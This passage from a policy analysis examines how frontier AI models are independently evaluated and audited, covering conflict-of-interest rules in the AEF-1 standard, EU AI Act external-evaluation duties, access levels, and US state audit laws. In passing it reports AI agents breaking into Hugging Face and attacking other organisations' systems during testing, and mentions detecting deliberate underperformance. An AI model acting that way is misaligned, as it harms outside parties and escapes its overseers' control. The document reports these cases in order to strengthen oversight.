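*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditors of AI companies. It also cites the PCAOB's record to support a board that would set rules for auditors and discipline them. That record is better evidence for supervising auditors than for changing who pays them, because American companies still pay their own auditors.

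Public money can pay for government testers, such as the staff of AISI, which has an annual budget of about £66 million. A public body can also appoint private assessors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts fewer conflicts of interest when the company does not hire the auditor, and a wider range of expertise than a government could employ itself. It also notes that the appointment process could cause delays and that private assessors might need security clearances to see sensitive evidence. If the assessors also sold other services to the company, they would have the same conflict of interest as Arthur Andersen.

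In the arrangement closest to the Gujarat experiment, a levy would fund the assessments, a public body would assign the assessors, and a separate team would recheck a random sample of their work. Even then, assessors would need access to the developer's models and records. Plants in Gujarat had to use the auditor they were assigned, but an AI developer that grants access voluntarily can still turn an assigned assessor away.

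## Rules on conflicts of interest: the AEF-1 standard and its critics

Changing who pays an assessor doesn't remove other conflicts of interest, such as a job offer from the developer or a husband's shares in it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations involved in evaluating AI, addresses some of these ties in its AEF-1 standard. In two essays in November and December 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry and that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He is right about most of the gaps in AEF-1's checklist, but the standard also includes a general duty to disclose conflicts, which covers more than the checklist does.

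### What AEF-1 requires

The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others, and cites a first version updated on 4 December 2025. Stosz works for Transluce and chairs the Forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Foster works for METR. The writers know the work well, but their employers have to meet the standard, so they had a reason to avoid rules those employers would fail.

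*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any questions they like, and should ideally be able to study its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how they present the results.

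Bak-Coleman quotes AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The standard also includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their findings. Under these rules, an evaluator that the developer controls fails the standard, but one whose staff have serious conflicts can apparently meet section 2.4 by disclosing them.

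METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Transluce will also use the standard to report the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

### Former jobs and job offers

One question on the checklist is whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone can truthfully answer no if they resigned from such a job last month, have just finished a consulting contract with the developer, or have a job offer from it.

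In one of his three examples, Bak-Coleman says that an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, and that METR still answered "No" to the question. That answer was accurate. His source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks even though the question did not require it to. Disclosure is much better than silence, but the evaluator still worked on the assessment.

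His other examples concern earlier work for OpenAI. One researcher had consulted for the company on persuasion risks, and OpenAI listed them as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. The same researcher later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the AEF-1 checklist in that report did not mention the earlier job. He offers no evidence that any of these ties changed a finding, but he argues that an evaluator can fill in the checklist accurately and still leave out facts that many readers would want to know.

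The general duty in section 2.4 arguably covers all three cases, since a recent job or a possible future one is a potential conflict. But it leaves evaluators to decide which ties are relevant. A specific question would give them less room for a convenient answer, which is why scientific journals usually set a look-back period. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

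### Competitors and relatives

Section 2.2 applies only to control by the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic could therefore control a group that evaluates OpenAI, although the group would have to disclose any stake Anthropic held. A competitor's influence would tend to make a report too harsh, and a report that is too harsh can mislead the public as much as one that is too lenient.

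The Forum's letter, published ten weeks before Bak-Coleman's first essay, has a better rule. It calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, which excludes control by competitors too. It would also rule out evaluators that do other significant business with these companies or accept rewards that depend on what they find. But evaluators report against AEF-1, not the letter, which is a list of requests to companies.

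Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. If Anthropic still holds a small stake, neither section 2.2 nor the letter's rule on ownership would stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, the main danger is probably that confidential knowledge could reach a rival, not that the public would get a biased report. Strictly limiting what Goodfire can share with its investors would reduce that danger more than disclosing the stake would.

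The rules on relatives appear to cover shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical case outside these rules, in which an evaluator has given his shares in the company to his sister, while their father invests in the company and funds the evaluator's organisation. No question on the checklist would reveal either tie. Any rule about relatives needs a limit, because few people know everything their siblings own. The Forum could ask only about relatives' holdings that the evaluator knows of, which would still cover shares he gave away himself.

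### Dependence on future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure on evaluators who want access to the developer's next model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, gives some idea of this pressure. METR wrote that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, but that it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader who commented on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could have left the process without the public knowing, and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR disclosed these limits, but disclosure does not give customers and lawmakers the comparison they might want.

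Adan and colleagues studied how far twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 depended on other people's resources. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access they needed were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the method, which counts control of these resources as one of the things that determine independence. But the study also raises the question of whether an evaluator could publish a hostile report and still test the company's next model, which a standard for a single evaluation is likely to miss.

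The Forum's letter calls for companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer is less able to restrict access once it sees what the evaluator is finding. This would protect the current review but would not guarantee that the evaluator is invited to the next one. That guarantee would have to come from a long-term contract or from the law.

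### Funders and effective altruism

In his first essay, Bak-Coleman traces the evaluators' funding. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of these organisations. Much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and treats catastrophic risks from AI as a priority. He makes exceptions for a few of the Forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. In his second essay, he adds that AEF-1 allows the evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

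He asks how the public would react if oil companies' inspectors were funded in a similar way, and doubts that routing the money through a charity would reassure anyone. The comparison is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not show that any donor has asked an evaluator for a favourable finding. He made his diagram of the ties with extensive help from AI and invited readers to correct it. It shows who is connected to whom, but not whether those connections changed a report.

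Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This stops the donors from profiting personally, but a charity that keeps the shares has more money to give away when the AI company does well, so the evaluators it funds still have an indirect interest in the company's success. The charity could remove that interest by selling the shares. Until then, evaluators could at least ask their largest funders what they hold and publish the answers.

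The dispute over effective altruism is also about beliefs. Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims". An evaluator who believes them might overstate a danger, or spend too much time on catastrophes and too little on everyday harms. Commercial bias favours reassuring reports, so it would push the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Conflict-of-interest rules do not cover beliefs, and excluding people for their opinions would leave very few who know the subject.

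The Forum responds that companies should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them say publicly where they disagree. The letter's signatories include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who are better known for their work on the present harms and limits of AI than for warnings of catastrophe. Their support suggests that the conditions appeal to people outside effective altruism, though signing the letter doesn't mean they vouch for the independence of the Forum's members.

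This argument became more politically important in September, when executives of six technology companies pledged at a meeting with President Trump to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported. If companies are largely left to police themselves, those who count as independent will have a lot of influence.

### Stricter rules in medicine and accounting

Some professions require more than disclosure. According to Bak-Coleman, when the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write clinical guidelines, they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. The member can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects, a practice called recusal.

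American rules for financial auditors are stricter still. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. People who move from the client to the accounting firm cannot help audit any period in which they worked for the client. Members of the audit team, their spouses and their dependants cannot own the client's shares. An auditor considering a job with the client must leave the audit until the job is no longer a possibility.

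Brundage and colleagues propose milder rules for AI, which ban direct stakes only for lead auditors and require no cooling-off periods below AAL-2. Evaluators can set stricter rules for themselves. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, requires a full written account of any potential conflicts among the staff on a risk assessment and of what those staff contributed. METR must then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the account would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is broad enough to cover former jobs, relatives and job offers, but METR applies it to its own staff and may imagine a more trusting outsider than Bak-Coleman would.

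### An assessor with three ties

Suppose Maria left an AI developer a year ago and now leads an outside evaluation of its newest model. Her husband owns $200,000 of the developer's shares. The developer has also offered her a job paying $250,000 a year more than she earns now.

| Rules | Her former job | Her husband's shares | The job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 checklist | Not covered | Disclose | Not covered |
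| AEF-1 general duty | Disclose if relevant | Disclose if relevant | Disclose if relevant |
| METR's own policy | Write down, then judge the effect on trust | Write down, then judge the effect on trust | Write down, then judge the effect on trust |
| PNAS look-back period | Disclose | Disclose if the journal counts relatives' holdings | Disclose if the journal counts job offers |
| Proposals by Brundage and colleagues | Cooling-off period from AAL-2 | Forbidden if the ban on lead auditors' stakes extends to spouses | Disclose |
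| American financial audits | May audit only periods after she left | Forbidden | Forbidden while she is considering it |

The size of each interest matters too. Suppose a damaging report would reduce the value of the shares by 5% and make the developer 20 percentage points more likely to withdraw the offer. Maria's husband would lose $10,000. Her expected loss would be 20% of $250,000, or $50,000, in the first year alone. On these invented figures, the AEF-1 checklist omits an interest five times as large as the one it covers.

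### Why disclosure does not remove the bias

If Maria discloses all three ties, readers learn that she has reasons to favour the developer, but not how much those reasons affected her work. Suppose she reports that 2 of 20 attack methods got past the model's safeguards, and sincerely believes that 20 were enough. An impartial evaluator might have reported the same result, or might have tried ten more methods and found four more that worked.

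When an evaluator discloses a conflict of interest, readers still cannot work out the results of tests she did not run. If they dismiss her report, they may lose accurate findings, and if they accept it as it stands, the disclosure has made no difference. Disclosure is more useful when readers can consult another evaluation. A doctor who distrusts one drug trial may be able to find another, but an unreleased AI model may have had only one outside evaluation.

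Recusal reduces the bias by changing who makes the decisions. Maria could explain how the developer's systems work and suggest attacks, while a colleague without ties to the company chose the tests, judged the results and wrote the report. The evaluation would still benefit from most of what she knows. Recusal works only if her colleague knows enough to disagree with her and does not depend on her for promotion.

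### The shortage of experts

Strict rules could exclude people whom evaluators badly need, because the field is small and many of its experts used to work for the companies it assesses. If evaluators had to exclude everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years, they might miss problems that a former employee would spot quickly.

That is a good reason to avoid long bans, but not to leave former jobs off a checklist, because disclosing them excludes nobody. Conflicts over job offers are also easier to avoid than conflicts over past employment, because an evaluator can postpone job talks until the report is out or hand the work to a colleague.

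AEF-1 is meant to set minimum conditions, and conflicts of interest are only one of its subjects, so Bak-Coleman's comparison of its 19 pages with the one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is a little unfair. His stronger criticism is that almost all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

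People involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 after his first essay, which led to the second. The Forum could fix several of the problems he found by adding checklist questions about jobs in the past four years, current discussions about future jobs, relatives' holdings that the evaluator knows about, and funders' stakes in AI companies. But it would need to ban control by a competitor, because readers can't correct a report for a rival's influence.

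## Outside evaluation under European Union law

Evaluators that adopt AEF-1 still need developers to give them access to their models. In the European Union, granting access is no longer entirely voluntary. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, and developers that sign its accompanying Code of Practice commit to have independent outsiders test those models before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also been able to evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that refuses access. By early December it had sent companies questions but had not announced any fines.

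### How the Code builds on the Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble allows for testing by either the developer's staff or independent outsiders.

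The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers that sign it must write a risk framework with measurable risk levels, and may release a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

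Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, though the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that refuses to sign could therefore argue that its internal tests satisfy Article 55, but it would have to persuade the AI Office without being able to rely on the Code.

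### What counts as an outside evaluation

Before putting a model on the market, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it for each systemic risk, unless an exemption applies. These tests are in addition to the developer's own.

Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect this freedom. The Code does not specify how much income from one developer counts as financial dependence. An evaluator that gets 2% of its revenue from the developer would probably qualify as independent and one that gets 60% probably would not, but cases in between are unclear. Like AEF-1, the definition does not clearly rule out an evaluator controlled by a competitor.

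An adequately qualified evaluator knows the risk well, has experience of testing models, can keep information secure, and has agreed to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. The developer must then provide enough of the following for a rigorous test:

- Access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results.
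- Time, with at least 20 business days being suitable for most tests.
- Computing power and engineering support.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. This makes it harder for the developer to train a model to pass the test or to block only the attacks the evaluator tried.

Giving an outside evaluator 20 business days would significantly constrain a fast release. An evaluator that started work on the day OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra would have had only 19 business days before the launch.

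Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access after release. They must publish how they select these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules. Except in unusual cases, they cannot delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This limit is much better than the terms of METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, which Anthropic could veto. But the Code sets no such deadline for tests before release, when the findings would be most useful to customers.

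### How a developer could avoid the duty

A developer does not need an outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

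Suppose the reference model scores 60% and 45% on two quick hacking benchmarks, and the new model scores 59% and 45%. If the developer foresees no new way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, the new model is exempt from outside cyber tests. It would not be exempt if its second score were 70%. If that score were 47%, the developer would have to judge whether the increase was minor enough to ignore.

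The Code leaves it unclear whether an exempt model can be the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive two-point increases would take the score from 45% to 65% without any outside test. Still, the exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, and it is hard to use at the frontier. For example, Astra was so much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI could not plausibly have used Sol as the reference for cyber risk.

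The other exemption applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, some developers will search in good faith and find none. But a developer could also make its search likely to fail by offering low pay or a restrictive contract, or by rejecting applicants it expects to be difficult.

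The developer has to justify the lack of an outside evaluation in its report to the AI Office. To judge this justification, the office would need to see who applied, on what terms, and why the developer turned them down. It should also check when the search began. A call open for 20 business days followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks, even without contract negotiations, so a search that starts a month before launch is not early.

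A company can avoid the duty of outside evaluation by keeping a model internal. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but allows lighter tests, without outside evaluators, during development. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra might never have needed an outside evaluation, even if staff had used it heavily. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

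### Three levels of access

The Code often uses the word "appropriate" without specifying what access a particular test needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three Access Levels (ALs) to make this more precise. These levels describe what an evaluator can see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

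| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, a version without refusal training, filters that can be switched off, basic information about training, at least 20 business days | The model has an ability or weakness that the tests brought out | That the model has no hidden abilities or backdoors |
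| AL2, "grey box" | AL1, plus retraining on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of possible answers, responses from the filters, and details of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the model's full ability, and how well safeguards resist targeted attacks | Whether the developer's full test records support its claims |
| AL3, "white box" | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal activity and filters, detailed training information and complete internal test reports, for more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of ability, with a better chance of detecting deliberate underperformance | That no dangerous ability remains |

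The level of access affects what an evaluator can detect. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who can only ask the question and read the replies has about a 60% chance of missing it in 50 attempts (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). With AL2 access, the evaluator could see that the model assigns that answer a 1% probability, at least when the answer is short.

Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator could use the probabilities to infer parts of a model's design, and leaked details of a filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run these tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model.

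They match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, three phrases from the Code's definition of "appropriate". They treat AL1 as the minimum, suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. Yet Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they would have had more time even under AL1.

AL1 still looks too weak for a major release. The Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as retraining. If AL2 is the state of the art, an evaluator with only AL1 access will struggle to meet that standard. Charnock and colleagues accept that best practice may not be enough to comply, and that the Code is open to interpretation. They also had to infer current practice from public information. Their levels have no legal force, but the AI Office could adopt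 something similar through the taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission says the Office chairs.

### When the Commission does the testing

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. These powers give the Commission much more leverage than AISI has.

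*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out detailed rules for how the European Commission evaluates models, chooses experts and reaches decisions on fines. The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation*.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's March proposal. The Commission's evaluators could get a model's weights, the systems that run it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. As drafted, these provisions go further than OpenAI's embedded pilot and are close to the "employee-like access"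 that Altman promised. The Commission may have changed them in the final version.

The draft was weaker on conflicts of interest. The Commission would consider experts' ties to developers over the previous 12 months, including shared ownership, staff and contracts. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, objected that this left out research funding, donated computing and advisory roles. Experts would not have to declare their conflicts. By comparison, the EU's medicines regulator excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years.

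But Uuk proposed starting with a looser rule. He would let people move directly from AI companies to evaluation work until August 2028, because so few others are qualified, and then tighten the rules. He would also require evaluators to publish declarations of interests and ban them from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment.

The draft also set no minimum length for an evaluation and did not require the Commission to publish the findings. An evaluation could therefore be free of the developer's control without the public learning anything from it. Uuk recommended publishing summaries with trade secrets removed.

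Staffing is another constraint. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A unit that size is unlikely to test every important release, so most evidence will still come from developers and the evaluators they choose.

### Better evidence, but the same choice of evaluator

The Code requires signatories to report the results of all relevant evaluations, how they drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The results are evidence about the model itself, but much of the other information the Code requires is evidence of procedure, such as who is responsible for each risk and how the company made its decision.

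The developer still sets the risk levels that determine whether a result is acceptable. It must justify them to the AI Office, so they are harder to set carelessly than in a purely voluntary framework. The office also receives the developer's report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary.

The AI Office is less certain to receive the outside evaluator's own report, because the developer has to pass it on only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore leave the office relying on the developer's description of the evaluator's findings. The office could reduce this risk by asking developers to let evaluators send it their full reports directly.

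The developer also chooses the evaluator. It must cite the evaluator's qualifications to explain its choice, but it can pick the most lenient of several qualified groups. The Code has neither the random assignment nor the random rechecks of the Gujarat experiment. Article 92 removes the developer's choice, but only when the Commission decides to act. The Commission could deter weak evaluations by repeating a random sample of them. It might struggle to justify this legally, because the Act ties the Commission's evaluations to doubts about compliance or to systemic risks.

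### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this a first test of enforcement. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to the German news report *Hugging-Face-Hack* from Hardwareluxx. The Commission had considered the companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate.

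It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach also happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which could give OpenAI another argument against enforcement.

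In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg, said the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced any breach of the Act or published an evaluation of its own. It also had not published the companies' answers about outside evaluation, which should show whether they had used independent evaluators or claimed an exemption.

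## Outside audits under American state laws and voluntary accords

The United States had no federal law like the EU's AI Act when six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but states had already begun to write their own rules. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their risk frameworks. Illinois will also require them to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, however lax it is. California has also passed two laws about auditors.

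### Publication without an audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish reports on their models that cover risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, send the state regular summaries of their internal assessments, and report serious safety incidents.

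The internal summaries are useful because they cover models before release, when the EU's Code of Practice does not require outside evaluation. But the company writes the summaries itself. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier Californian proposals included third-party audits, but the final law did not. A developer can therefore comply without letting an outsider test its model. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

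New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if their developers make them available in New York. Companies that only use or host other developers' models are exempt.

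Lawmakers softened the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that they agreed to lower the penalties and define large developers by annual revenue above $500 million. They also agreed to set up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a charge before operating in the state. That money could spare the office the lack of resources that hampered enforcement of Local Law 144.

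### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It covers every developer that trains a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires annual outside audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification.

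The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit only of a company's compliance with one section of the law. Under that section, the company must publish a framework and follow it, report on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests instead that auditors will examine the models.

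The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including how much authority it gives the senior staff responsible for them. The law does not require the auditor to test a model or attack its safeguards. An auditor who wanted to would have to argue that access to the model was "reasonably necessary" to check compliance.

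Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not hire one if either party has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but not the one that seems to have corrupted audits in Gujarat, where auditors needed plants to hire them again. SB 315 does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, require developers to change auditors, or specifically address former jobs or job offers. It does require the auditor to name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts.

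Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, although the company can require them to work on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. METR and Redwood Research had no such protection in their summer test of OpenAI's monitors.

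The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The attorney general, who decides whether to sue, might therefore not see the most damaging passage. SB 315 exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters expected the state to have some, but the law does not explain how the state would get one.

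SB 315 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the outside auditor. OpenAI's limits on which employees can speak to its embedded assessors create a similar problem.

A company can release a model after an unfavorable audit and does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If it has broken its own framework or skips the audit, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a company might pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having a thorough one. Skipping it would also bring bad publicity, which may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

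### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 controls who can carry out certain audits, and SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of expertise for auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A group that only measures what a model can do would probably not have to register.

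AB 1405 bars more ties than SB 315 does:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it helped to build for the company.
- It may not assign someone who had a significant role in the audited work as the company's employee in the past 12 months.
- Nobody working on the audit may discuss a job with the company until their part in it is over.

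An earlier version would also have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept an offer as soon as the audit ends. This weakens the ban on job talks, because an auditor who hopes for an offer has a reason to please the company even if nobody mentions the job until then.

The difference between the two states' rules would affect a consulting firm like Accenture. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in mid-September that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. If Accenture wanted to do a covered audit of Anthropic, AB 1405 would require it to consider whether that relationship could impair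 its independence. SB 315 bans only a "financial interest", which it does not define. If the term covers only investments, the relationship might not disqualify Accenture in Illinois.

AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's own, so accounting firms don't have to follow two sets of rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about these accountants. Although an accounting licence is good evidence that someone understands independence, it isn't good evidence that they know about frontier AI.

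Business groups opposed the registry. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) objected to an earlier version. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow, and warned that a registry would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on.

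The Chamber's argument has some merit. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, and customers may treat a registration number as a sign of quality even though the state will publish a disclaimer. But the registry gives people somewhere to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Both would be useful even before auditors agree on how to test a safeguard.

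SB 813 could help produce the missing standards. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each year it must report to the state on its methods and any change in its funding that affects its independence.

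An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems. The final law has no commission and gives a smaller task to an existing agency. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", but this overstates its effect, because no company has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO).

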